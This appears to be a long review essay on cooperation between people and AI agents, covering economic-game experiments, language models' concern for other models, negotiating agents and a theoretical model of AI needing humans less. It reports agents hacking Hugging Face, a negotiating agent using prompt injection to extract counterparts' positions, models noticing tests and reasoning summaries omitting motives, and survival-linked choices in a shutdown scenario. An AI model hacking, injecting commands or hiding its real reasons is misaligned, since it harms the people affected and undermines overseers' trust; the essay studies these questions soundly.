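In most of these games, the AI's points were worth nothing to anyone, so a person who took 100 points instead of sharing 140 left nobody worse off. "Exploitation" is a harsh word for this, and the 2021 paper itself concedes that exploiting a machine without feelings may often be rational.

In four more experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI earned money for an institution it represented. People still exploited it in the trust game. They cooperated more in Chicken than earlier participants had, which the researchers attribute partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. An institution is also a fairly distant beneficiary. The cross-country paper cites research in which people shared more with a computer when its earnings determined another person's pay.

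Introducing an AI as somebody's delegate might therefore help it. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested this with 2,234 participants, who bargained in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a division that left the third with nothing. The points lost value every second, so delay hurt everyone.

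All the players were people, but some were labelled as AI on the other players' screens. Players didn't know their own labels. Some groups read that the AI players were independent agents, and others read that those players made decisions on behalf of humans.

In groups with both labels, players labelled human earned an average of 88 pence a round and players labelled AI earned 73 pence, about 18 percent less. Opening offers also favoured players labelled human. When players faced one opponent of each kind, those labelled human offered 3.3 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI, while those labelled AI offered 3.2 and 2.6.

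Players labelled AI were also in slightly fewer final agreements, 83.5 percent compared with 88.2 percent, but most of the earnings gap came from their getting less when they were included. They earned less even in agreements that all three players accepted. Guaranteeing AI delegates a place in every agreement would therefore not have guaranteed them an equal share.

Godazgar and colleagues predicted that players would keep more points for themselves in two-player deals with an AI than in deals with a human. Players kept 5.37 points on average with an AI and 5.26 with a human, a difference too small to support the prediction. This penalty differs from the one in the trust game because players offered the AI slightly less from the start, rather than failing to return a kindness. Perhaps they expected the AI to settle for less or thought it deserved less.

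Describing the AI as a delegate barely narrowed the gap, which was 16.0 pence with independent agents and 14.8 pence with delegates, although the experiment couldn't quite rule out a modest benefit. A person who sends an AI to negotiate might therefore get a worse deal than if they had made the same moves themselves.

### Repeated games and conversation

Even a selfish person can have a reason to return a machine's cooperation when they interact with it repeatedly. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people at two British university laboratories each play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Most played against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, and some played against another participant. All knew which kind of partner they had.

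Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. A lone defector earned 37 and the other player got nothing. After every round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average.

People cooperated with the AI in 49 percent of rounds when they couldn't chat with it, 84 percent when they chatted once before each game, and 85 percent when they chatted before every round. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person. That difference was borderline statistically significant overall and was no longer clear in the last three games.

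The experiment is good evidence that people will cooperate with an AI they can talk to, but weaker evidence that talking removes the machine penalty. Nobody played against another person without chat, so the experiment didn't measure whether there was a penalty to remove. The people who chatted with the AI were also at a different university from those who played the AI without chat or played another person, so some of the differences in results may come from differences between the students. People also had up to two minutes to chat with the AI before each round but only 40 seconds with another person, partly because the AI took time to reply.

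Self-interest may explain much of people's cooperation. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games and then mostly copied its partner's last move. Against a partner like that, steady cooperation earns an average of 5 × 30 = 150 points, while steady defection earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. People who kept defecting earned less money than they could have, probably because they didn't know what the AI would do, which they could learn by chatting with it once.

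Second players in the trust game, by contrast, know exactly what the AI has done, gain 30 points by exploiting it, and have no later round in which doing so could hurt them. The two experiments are therefore compatible, since people may cooperate with a machine when they benefit and still feel little obligation to it when they don't.

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people used. When they could chat before every round, about 40 percent of those with a human partner played Tit for Tat and 15 percent cooperated unconditionally. Among those with an AI partner, almost nobody played Tit for Tat and 40 percent cooperated unconditionally. This suggests that people reciprocated with humans but trusted the AI whatever it did.

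However, someone who always cooperates and someone who plays Tit for Tat behave identically until their partner defects. Only about 16 percent of rounds in these games with the AI came after any defection, so there was little data to distinguish the two strategies. The estimated increase in unconditional cooperation also fell just short of statistical significance.

Some people still took advantage of the AI. Cooperation broke down in 32 percent of the AI's games with chat before every round, and the human defected first in 95 percent of those. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64 percent of games, and the human almost always defected first.

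### When nobody can see what the AI did

People may also stop treating an AI differently when they can't single it out. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 participants in groups of three people and one computer-controlled player, which the screen labelled as either a human or an AI.

In each of ten rounds, players decided how many of their 100 tokens to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so a player got back only 0.375 tokens for each one they put in. Players saw the group's total contribution, but not who had contributed what.

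Labeling the fourth player as a human or an AI made almost no difference to how much people contributed. Under both labels, contributions started at around 40 to 50 tokens and fell to around 30 to 40. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, and the researchers ruled out a difference of more than 5, though the true margin of error may be somewhat wider because their analysis treated people in the same group as independent of one another. People contributed more when the others had contributed more in the previous round.

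The label had little chance to affect contributions, though. The computer-controlled player contributed everything in some groups, nothing in others, and the previous round's average in the rest, and even these differences had no clear effect on what people contributed. Anyone who held back tokens to exploit the AI would also have exploited two people.

Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 experiment by Kinga Makovi and colleagues, which did find a machine penalty in groups where participants believed that all their partners were machines. Allowing punishment increased cooperation but did not remove the penalty, which disappeared only when participants could both reward and punish. Rewards and punishments may give people in these groups a reason to cooperate with machines to which they feel no obligation, as repeated interaction does in pairs.

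### Disclosing that the partner is a machine

S#, the algorithm that combined strategy with cheap talk, cooperated well with people who weren't told that it was a machine. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested how much this secrecy matters. Their participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot, and the researchers told some the truth about their partner and lied to others. This separates the effect of how a bot plays from the effect of what people believe about it. Yasseri and colleagues report that the bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but that revealing that they were bots removed this advantage.

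Disclosure can therefore leave both sides worse off, since both the person and the bot gain from mutual cooperation. But later experiments suggest that the loss depends on what people can learn about the machine. In Jiang and colleagues' trust game, people at first avoided candidates labelled as bots and then came to prefer them. In the group-bargaining experiment, the gap between the labels showed no clear change over ten rounds with the same partners. A likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues' bots were more generous than the human candidates, whereas the "AI" players in the bargaining game were ordinary people, so their partners had no extra generosity to discover.

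Conversation may also reduce the loss of cooperation that occurs when people know their partner is an AI. Anwar and Georgalos told participants from the start that they would be playing an AI, and those who could chat with it still cooperated in about 85 percent of rounds. Karpus and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment with a robot that talked to people and didn't hide that it was a robot. People and the robot cooperated more efficiently than people did among themselves, although people cooperated less with the robot than with one another.

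Disclosure does not always weaken a machine's position. In the experiments described earlier, extortion scored higher than generosity only when students knew they were playing a computer. When an agent says it is a machine, people may therefore feel they owe it less, but they may also demand less fairness from it.

Karpus and colleagues raise the possibility of letting agents pass as human where this would increase cooperation, but warn that people who can't tell whether a partner is human might start to treat real people as they treat machines. Hiding that an agent is an AI is also inconsiderate if people want to know what they are dealing with, and the points in these games don't measure that interest.

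### When to be kind and when to retaliate

In *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, LMU Munich's account of the 2021 experiments, senior author Ophelia Deroy warns that people will use a robot selfishly if they realise it will be "cooperative no matter what". The AI in the experiments wasn't such a robot, since it cooperated only as often as people do. But the trust game came close to the situation she describes, because once the AI had cooperated, it could do nothing to hurt the second player.

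Whether an agent should be kind in such a situation depends on how much it cares about its partner. Suppose the agent moves first in the trust game. If 34 percent of people share, as in the United States, handing over the decision earns the agent 0.34 × 70, or about 24 points on average, while ending the game earns it 30. A selfish agent would end the game, and both players would miss the chance to earn 70 points each. If 56 percent share, as in Japan, handing over the decision earns about 39 points on average, so even a selfish agent would cooperate.

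Karpus and colleagues expect that machines that learn from their own dealings with people may come to predict less cooperation and offer less in return.

A considerate agent would cooperate in the American case too, as long as its λ is slightly above 0.1. If the person exploits it, the agent loses 30 points and the person gains 70. Cooperating is generous if the agent's points are worth nothing to anyone, but if the agent is acting for somebody else, whoever it represents bears the loss.

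In a repeated game, an agent can protect itself by reciprocating, and it can tell its partner in one short chat that it will do so. It can retaliate less than GPT-5.2 did. When people couldn't chat with GPT-5.2, it punished almost every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average and often until the end of the game. With the payoffs in that experiment, an agent playing Generous Tit for Tat could forgive half of all defections and still make cooperation the better choice for its partner. A partner who always defected would earn 145 points on average, compared with 150 for one who always cooperated.

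Mild retaliation still has to be reliable, and GPT-5.2's probably wasn't. When players could chat before every round, they carried out only half of their threats to punish a defection. The analysis combines threats from people and the AI, but people made a threat in only about 14 of the chats, so most of the 108 threats must have come from the AI. Anwar and Georgalos nevertheless attribute the bluffing to their participants. People cooperated in most rounds anyway, but in a longer relationship they might have learned to ignore the threats.

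An AI that is too altruistic may also fail to gain people's cooperation. Godazgar and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Wang, Song and colleagues, which reports that language-model agents overcame the machine penalty when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically.

A self-driving car that meets each driver only once can't usefully retaliate, and refusing to give way could cause a crash. Deroy points out that if nobody lets these cars join the traffic, they will form their own traffic jams at the side of the road. Any penalty for shutting them out would have to come from someone else, like the police officer whose presence made pedestrians less likely to step out in front of cars.

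## Do language models take the other party's interests into account?

The designers of the agents described so far chose how much weight to give a partner's payoff. A language model has no such caring coefficient, so researchers have to estimate any concern it has for another party from what it does. Any such concern comes from the combined effects of its training and its prompt. The model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers then train it on example answers and reward the kinds of answer they want. When the model is used, the prompt describes the situation it is in.

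The prompt alone can shift the estimate substantially. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that conditioning models on an SVO brought their choices in a sequential dilemma closer to those of human participants. The story around a game also matters. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, GPT-4 cooperated in a one-off prisoner's dilemma between friends, and its stated reason was that it would have no later chance to repair the friendship. Game theorists usually treat the lack of a later round as a reason to defect.

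### What the games can measure

Most tests of language models come from experimental economics.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: one player divides a sum and the other has no say | Giving with no prospect of a return | Whether the model wanted the sum in the first place |
| Trust game, second player | Repaying a kindness when there is nothing more to gain | Whether the model would be kind first |
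| Public-goods game: players pay into a pot that benefits all of them | Giving up points for a group | Whether the model wants to help the others or just match them |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Retaliation and forgiveness | Whether the model cares or expects a return |
| A choice that gains the model something and costs the other party more | How much harm a given gain outweighs | Whether the model would do the same to somebody real |

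Gifts in the dictator game are also evidence about the form of a model's concern. An agent that maximises its own payoff plus λ times the recipient's gives nothing if λ is below 1 and everything if λ is above 1, because each token it gives away lowers its own payoff by 1 and adds λ to the sum. An agent with Fehr and Schmidt's aversion to being ahead gives either nothing or exactly half. Any other gift needs a different explanation, such as imitation of the mixed behaviour in human records.

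In *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, Johnson and Obradovich (2023) ran the dictator game on four OpenAI models in December 2022. The stakes were between 10 and 1,000 tokens, the units in which OpenAI sells the use of its models, and the researchers actually bought them. To test whether the models would try to get tokens at all, they first let each one choose an amount for itself. The most capable model, text-davinci-003, took the maximum in 92 percent of these trials. The other three did so in less than 20 percent, so their tiny gifts in the dictator game are not evidence of selfishness.

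The model text-davinci-003 gave a median share of 32 to 36 percent to another model, 22 percent to the human experimenter and 24 percent to a charity. Its gifts clustered at nothing and at half. Johnson and Obradovich compare this preference for other models to favouring one's own group. But the gifts also differed in kind, since other models received tokens to run on, while the experimenter and the charity received money. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but few later studies have compared a model's generosity towards people and other models so directly.

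### GPT-4 in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games against one another, simple programs and, in the last part of the study, people. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got nothing.

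One of the programs defected in the first round and cooperated in every round after that, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it after the defection. GPT-4 was then told in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and it defected in all ten rounds. Since nothing GPT-4 did could change this partner's moves, each round can be treated as a separate game. An agent with λ above 1/4 would have cooperated in the nine rounds in which the partner cooperated, because 8 + 8λ then exceeds 10. GPT-4 therefore played like an agent with λ below 1/4.

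However, when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 started to cooperate again after a defection, so the earlier result should not be recorded as GPT-4's caring coefficient.

The other game Akata and colleagues examined closely was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option pays GPT-4 10 points and its partner 7, and the other option reverses this. People often coordinate by taking turns. When the partner was a program that took turns, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only five of ten rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner earned 35. Taking turns would have earned each of them 85.

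A purely selfish player would also have taken turns, so GPT-4's failure to do so is not necessarily a sign that it was inconsiderate. GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves correctly from the fifth round on but did not act on its predictions. Akata and colleagues corrected this by having GPT-4 state what it expected the other player to do before it chose its own move. With human partners, the same instruction led to more successful coordination and more mutual cooperation, and people more often thought GPT-4 was human. A model can therefore become a better partner without changing how much weight it gives to the partner's payoff.

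GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models don't all play as it did. GPT-5.2 cooperated with people at first and then mostly copied their last move. Newer models aren't always kinder. Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which reinforcement learning has trained to work through a problem before answering. In six economic games, the reasoning models cooperated less and were less likely to punish free riders. Groups with more reasoning models also earned less over repeated rounds.

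### How much is another model's credit worth?

Perrault and Wilder (2026) made the most direct attempt to separate caring about the other party from expecting something in return, in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. They placed three recent models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, in a fictitious environment where a model earns credits by completing tasks. Each round costs 10 credits, and a model whose balance falls below zero is shut down permanently. The other party was always another model that existed only in the prompt.

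In one set of choices, the model chose between 40 credits for the other model and a different amount for itself. The researchers varied that amount until the model chose each option about half the time. If this happens at 20 credits, the model values the other model's credits half as much as its own. This exchange rate is the caring coefficient λ, at least for credits.

Perrault and Wilder then changed what the prompt said about the other model and about who would learn of the choice. A model that is generous only because it expects something back should become more generous when future partners can see its record, while this should make little difference to a model that cares about the other party for its own sake.

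GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as much as its own (an exchange rate of 1) when the prompt described that model as its "continuation", a "fork" of itself or a model with similar goals. The rate was lower for other models. When its choices were public, it valued other models' credits more highly and gave up more of the tasks it preferred, so part of its generosity depended on reputation. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly.

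Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other model's credits as highly as its own, and publicity barely changed that. It also let itself be shut down to keep the other model running, but was less willing to do so when the prompt described that model as spending its spare resources on video games. Perrault and Wilder conclude that Fable's cooperation was largely not instrumental, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's was partly instrumental. However, Fable refused to answer 43 of 48 shutdown questions in one of the public conditions, so the estimate for that condition rests on five answers.

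Valuing both parties' credits equally, an exchange rate of 1, did not always protect the other party. In another choice, GPT-5.6 Sol could take 100 credits for itself, but the other model would then be shut down because it was one credit short. GPT-5.6 Sol usually took the credits when the other model was its own continuation, the case in which its exchange rate was 1. It acted as if only the total number of credits mattered, and 100 is more than 1. If survival is worth more to the other party than the credits it needs to survive, weighing only credits leaves out most of the harm.

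GPT-5.6 Sol often gave up its own existence to provide 10,000 credits to a model described as a "continuation", but almost never did so for a "fork". Both words gave it the same information, that the other model had the same weights and the same conversation so far. Perrault and Wilder interpret the difference as concern that depends on how close the other model seems, since a fork would be just as useful an ally as a continuation. The model could equally have picked up a hint in the prompt about which answer was expected. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that current models' dispositions are not very stable and that changes in framing can alter behaviour dramatically.

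Concern for other models isn't necessarily good for people, either. Perrault and Wilder mention that in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents appeared to sacrifice their own chances of completing the task to help the group. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether they valued the group's success for its own sake or merely had the same goal as the others, but in either case they disregarded the company's interests.

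There is less evidence on cases where the other party is a person. In Jiang and colleagues' trust game, GPT-4o bots returned more to people than human candidates did, but the bots were competing to be chosen, so generosity was also in their interest. A study like Perrault and Wilder's, with a person in place of the other model, would be a better test of considerateness.

### What post-training and long histories do

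Models might become more cooperative in post-training, since developers reward helpful and polite answers. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *COOPSHIFT* on seven families of small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared three stages of each family: the pretrained model, the model after training on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Three or more copies of the same model played each game for 200 rounds, again with no human players.

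The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices when models could see the last 40 rounds and the payoffs favoured cooperation most.

| Game | Pretrained | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60 | 43 | 42 |
| Shared resource that players can overuse | 68 | 31 | 24 |
| Paying to benefit two others | 54 | 16 | 12 |
| Volunteering for a job that only one needs to do | 81 | 52 | 46 |
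| Joining a project that needs enough participants | 87 | 81 | 85 |

The drop is large, but it doesn't show that post-training removed a concern for others. In the game where players could give up points to benefit two others, pretrained models cooperated in 53 to 54 percent of cases, whether the total benefit was 2.4 times what the player gave up or only 1.1 times. An agent that cared about the others would be more willing to give up points when they gained more. Choices that are nearly evenly split and don't vary with the payoffs look more like a failure to engage with the game than like kindness. After post-training, the models responded somewhat to the payoffs and mostly kept their points.

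They weren't serving their own interests very well either. The prompt gave a 99 percent chance of another round, and steady mutual cooperation would have earned each copy more than mutual refusal.

Cooperation also fell when Liu and colleagues showed the models 40 rounds of history instead of 2. The drop was about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points after training on example answers, and 11 points after the final stage of training. The researchers suggest a feedback loop in which one copy sees a defection and stops cooperating, the others see this, and none of them readily starts again. Two Tit for Tat players can get stuck the same way after a mistake. If an assistant remembers months of dealings with someone, that memory could make an old misunderstanding last, though the experiment didn't test this with people.

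To see whether models were looking ahead, Liu and colleagues also showed them records of earlier play and told some of them that the current round of a public-goods game was the last. Earlier play should not change what a selfish player does in the last round, which is to keep its points, or what a player with a fixed, high λ does, which is to contribute. But showing the records lowered contributions by 16 percentage points after training on example answers and by 12 after the final training stage. This resembles reciprocity in Fehr and Gächter's strict sense, although the effect varied so much between model families, particularly after the final stage, that it may not be typical.

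A test with a single decision can give the wrong impression of how much a model considers the other party's interests. In one-off public-goods games, the final stage of training made models about 9 points more cooperative than training on example answers alone, but this advantage disappeared over 200 rounds.

Results also depend on which models play together. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, measured how similarly 23 open models represent the same texts internally, and had all 276 possible pairs play four games. In the public-goods game, each dollar a player contributed returned 65 cents to that player and 65 cents to the partner. The analysis predicts that a pair at the top of the similarity scale would finish with about a third more money than a pair at the bottom. Differences in general ability or in how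 much the models contributed didn't explain this.

Potter and colleagues define cooperation broadly enough to include another game, in which a model had to guess a word from its partner's hint. Pairs of similar models did much better at this too. A selfish model has as much reason as a caring one to guess correctly, so the study is better evidence that similar models understand each other than that they care about each other. The link between similarity and cooperation was strongest for the layers that process a text first, which fits this interpretation. This also suggests that good cooperation between copies of one model may be a poor guide to how well that model will cooperate with a person.

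### Negotiating for one person with another

Many language-model agents will represent a person, called the principal, in dealings with another party, called the counterpart. If such an agent gives weight to the counterpart's payoff, any resulting loss falls on the principal.

How serious this is depends on λ and on what the two sides are negotiating about. Suppose an agent represents a landlord. Lowering the rent by £10 costs the landlord £10 and saves the tenant £10, so an agent with λ below 1 won't do it out of concern for the tenant. But if an earlier moving-in date costs the landlord £10 and is worth £50 to the tenant, an agent with λ above 0.2 would offer it for nothing. A purely loyal agent would offer it only in return for something worth more than £10 to the landlord. A moderately considerate agent therefore won't lower the price for the other side's sake, but it may grant other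 concessions without asking for anything in return.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) has the largest body of evidence on how such agents fare. Vaccaro and colleagues invited people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, as Axelrod had invited programs, and 253 took part. The agents all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and held about 120,000 negotiations with one another over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair. GPT-4.5 rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs.

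Warm agents reached agreement more often and left their counterparts with a better impression, but they got less from the deals they made. In the tenancy and job negotiations, where the parties could gain by trading one issue against another, warm agents still earned more overall because their negotiations broke down less often. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 80 percent of negotiations and gets 50 points from each, while a cold agent reaches a deal in 60 percent and gets 60 points from each. The warm agent averages 40 points per negotiation and the cold one 36. A principal who can easily find another counterpart should lose less from a breakdown, and may do better with the cold agent.

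The warm agents' counterparts seem to have gotten better deals as well as a pleasant conversation. In a dispute over price, whatever one side fails to claim goes to the other. In the more complex negotiations, warmth had no clear effect on the total value of completed deals, so the points that warm agents gave up probably went to their counterparts too. Dominant agents, by contrast, earned more from each deal while the total value shrank.

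The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message for the model reading it to obey. It got its counterparts to reveal their bargaining positions and then pressed them whenever they offered less. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4 percent. The agent with the best overall result had instructions to prepare thoroughly before negotiating and to keep its reasoning hidden. It reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its counterparts' impressions. So a principal doesn't always have to choose between a good deal and a satisfied counterpart.

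The counterpart in all these negotiations was a model. In an unfinished part of the project, 259 people negotiated with the agents, and their ratings correlated moderately (0.54) with the models' ratings. This supports using models' ratings as a rough guide to people's impressions, but it doesn't show that warmth has the same effect on the deals people get. People are also unlikely to obey an injected command. The competition measured the effect of what the principals wrote, so it can't show how much GPT-4o-mini would have cared about a counterpart without their instructions.

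### Training models to cooperate

Researchers have also tried to train models further to make them cooperate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained several open models without encouraging cooperation. They used ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent maximising its own score in games with another learning agent.

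In one of their games, two players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. Suppose there are ten hats worth 10 points each to the first player and 1 to the second, and ten books with the values reversed. If both players claim only their favourites, each gets 100 points. If both claim everything, the rules split each pile in half and each player gets 55. A player who claims everything while the other claims only favourites gets 105 and leaves the other with 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but any λ above 0.1 is enough to make an agent claim only its favourites, because claiming everything gains it 5 points and reduces its partner's score by 50.

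The models started out fairly cooperative, but training made them greedy in all three games tested, even though it didn't reward them for hurting a partner. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model that was too trusting.

One remedy is to reward each agent for the pair's total score, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1 in training, but others may be able to exploit the resulting agents. Piche and colleagues instead adapted advantage alignment, the method in which an agent learns to help or harm its partner depending on how well the agent itself has done so far. Their agents cooperated with one another and stopped cooperating with greedy partners. A new agent trained against a fixed copy of one of them learned to cooperate because exploiting the copy didn't work.

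These agents reciprocate to increase their own long-run payoff, so the training made them cooperate without making them care about their partner's interests. The results also come from the games the agents trained on, with other models as partners, so they don't show how such an agent would treat a person who is slow to retaliate.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) presents CREDIT, a method that rewards models for the steps that lead to cooperation. The researchers developed it in a game where agents pass on warnings, then applied it to other games. In two games about shared resources, a small Qwen model never achieved the team's goal before optimisation but often did afterwards. Across the games, however, more of the intended cooperative behaviour did not reliably bring more success or a higher total payoff, so a model can learn to perform the cooperative step without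 the others benefiting from it.

The method also used targets specific to each game. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work in several games, but not that concern learned in one game carries over to another. If it did, an agent that had learned to leave hats for its partner would also leave milk in the fridge without further training.

### Are the models reciting, or playing to the examiner?

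The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may be repeating text about the game from its training data. Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the order of the options, the units and the cover story, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in almost every version. Piche and colleagues removed the name of the game and called the moves A and B. These changes rule out the possibility that a model is only responding to particular words, but it could still recognise the pattern of payoffs.

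Games with unfamiliar payoffs are a harder test. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that models reproduced the overall pattern of human cooperation, and it presents preregistered predictions for games outside the range that people had played. If those predictions hold up, the models have learned more than a list of known results. But predicting how often people cooperate is a different ability from caring about a partner, and a model that imitated people accurately would also reproduce their selfish choices.

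Reciting a memorised strategy becomes a practical problem when circumstances change. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models did as well as Tit for Tat or better against 240 classical strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they were worse than people at adapting when the environment changed. A model using a memorised strategy would produce these results, but so would one that reasons well and adapts slowly.

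A model may also notice that it is being tested and choose what it thinks the examiner wants to see. Perrault and Wilder searched for signs of this in the models' reasoning and stated reasons. In the ordinary version of their environment, GLM 5.3 mentioned that the situation might be artificial in 19 percent of responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it in 4 of 400 responses across all versions. These figures are minimum estimates of how often the models suspected a test, because most responses didn't mention one even when the prompt explicitly described the situation as a test.

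That version also told the models that their reward was the number of credits they collected, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much more selfish in it. The change can't be attributed to test awareness alone, because the prompt also gave the models a new goal. Still, a small change to the prompt was enough to change their measured concern for others.

A model's reasoning doesn't reliably show why it made a choice. When publicity made GPT-5.6 Sol more generous, the summaries of its reasoning often understated the role of reputation or left it out almost entirely. GLM 5.3's full reasoning was more informative, but it also left some changes in its choices unexplained.

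Perrault and Wilder nevertheless warn against dismissing a model's behaviour as unreal because the model was guessing what people expected. Language models make such guesses all the time, including when they act for real principals. A tenant benefits from a fair lease whether the landlord's agent cared about her or only inferred that it was expected to be fair. But the difference matters to her if the landlord later prompts the agent to get as much as it can.

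## Does mutual benefit last if the AI needs the human less and less?

Reciprocity protects a person only while the agent would lose something if that person stopped cooperating. The students who refused to cooperate with extortionate programs lowered those programs' earnings. If the programs could have earned just as much without the students, refusing would not have affected their earnings.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models what happens as AI systems come to need people less. He concludes that humans stay better off than they were before AI only if they keep enough leverage over the AI or the AI cares enough about them. This result is theoretical. Nobody has measured how much AI depends on people in the model's sense, and the numbers below only illustrate its equations.

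### What each side could get alone

The model has two parties, the human population and the AI population, which divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share x, their payoff is

human payoff = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. If AI raises s to 3, they reach the same payoff with a third of the resources.

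The AI uses the rest for its own goal and produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. It reaches this output only if humans get enough to sustain the labour and institutions it relies on, a threshold Mohseni sets at 5 percent of the resources in his main example. Otherwise its output is multiplied by θ, its independence, which runs from 0 (it can do nothing without humans) to 1 (it doesn't need them). An AI with all the resources and no human help therefore produces κθ.

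An AI that doesn't care about humans accepts a deal only if κ(1 − x) is more than κθ, so the human share x has to be below 1 − θ. The table shows this limit for κ = 100 and s = 3.

| AI's independence (θ) | AI's output alone | Limit on the human share | Human payoff at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 60% | 0.83 |
| 0.67 | 67 | 33% | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20% | 0.45 |
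| 1 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

Once θ passes two thirds, no deal the AI would accept leaves humans as well off as before. Capability cancels out of the condition, so an AI ten times as capable would have the same limit if it needed humans just as much. Mohseni assumes that independence rises with capability, but the model doesn't show this.

### Bargaining power and competition

Humans may get much less than the limit. In the model, the two sides agree on the share that maximises

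(human payoff − d_H)^(1 − p) × (AI payoff − d_A)^p

where p is the AI's bargaining power, and d_H and d_A are what each side would get if bargaining failed. For humans, this can be worse than life before AI, even without a war, because an AI could outbid them for land and energy.

Suppose θ is 0.4 and humans would lose half their old payoff if bargaining failed. With equal bargaining power, humans get just under 33 percent of the resources, slightly less than they need. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, their share falls to about 13 percent and their payoff to 0.32. The AI then produces 87 instead of the 40 it could produce alone. Both sides accept this peaceful deal, even though it leaves humans with half their old payoff.

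Competition among AIs can raise the human share. If several AIs bid to work with the human population and only one can, each will raise its offer until winning is worth no more than losing. That happens at a human share of 1 − θ, so at θ = 0.4 competition lifts the share from 13 percent to 60 percent. But at θ = 0.8 it can't lift the share above 20 percent, and at θ = 1 the AIs have nothing to bid for, because competition doesn't create demand for what humans supply. AIs that are copies of one model might also bargain as a single party, which would remove the competition.

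Competition among humans has the opposite effect. If an AI can buy the same input from several groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small elite that controls the chips and their supply chain stays above its old payoff until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. The rest of the population already needs the AI to care about them at θ = 0.5 to stay above their old payoff.

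Humans could also get a share by threatening the AI with losses. If θ is 1, they can keep the third they need only if they can destroy more than a third of what the AI could produce. A threat to destroy 40 units is enough when the AI can produce 100 (κ = 100), but not when it can produce 1,000, because 40 units is then only 4 percent of its output. Mohseni doesn't count this as mutual benefit, because the AI would be better off if there were no humans.

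### How much would the AI have to care?

When θ is 1, any benefit to humans has to come from the AI caring about them. Mohseni weights the human payoff by α and the AI's own goal by 1 − α, which leads to the same choices as a caring coefficient of λ = α/(1 − α).

When κ = 100, leaving humans a third of the resources reduces the AI's output by 33.3 units and raises the human payoff from 0 to 0.63. The AI prefers this to keeping everything only if λ, the weight it places on the human payoff, is above 33.3/0.63, or about 53. This minimum applies however the two sides bargain.

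An AI with all the bargaining power has to care about humans even more, because it can stop giving them resources once it values the next unit more for its own goal than for humans. When humans have a third of the resources, another unit is worth 100 to the AI's goal and about 1.1 to humans, so the AI keeps giving only if λ, the weight it puts on human interests, is above 91. An AI with λ = 60 would stop when humans had about 20 percent.

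These figures depend on the units used in the weighted sum, but the trend doesn't. At κ = 1,000, the threshold is ten times as high. It keeps rising with capability as long as the AI can always use more resources and gets more out of them than before.

Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals, and the required care depends heavily on it. He computed that requirement for 294 combinations of parameters in which the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could seriously harm humans. The median was equivalent to a λ of about 62 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and about 1 when it didn't.

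### Caring about a measurement

Training may teach an AI to care about something measurable that stands in for the human payoff, such as reported satisfaction. Mohseni represents this proxy as a mixture:

proxy = ψ × human payoff + (1 − ψ) × a constant

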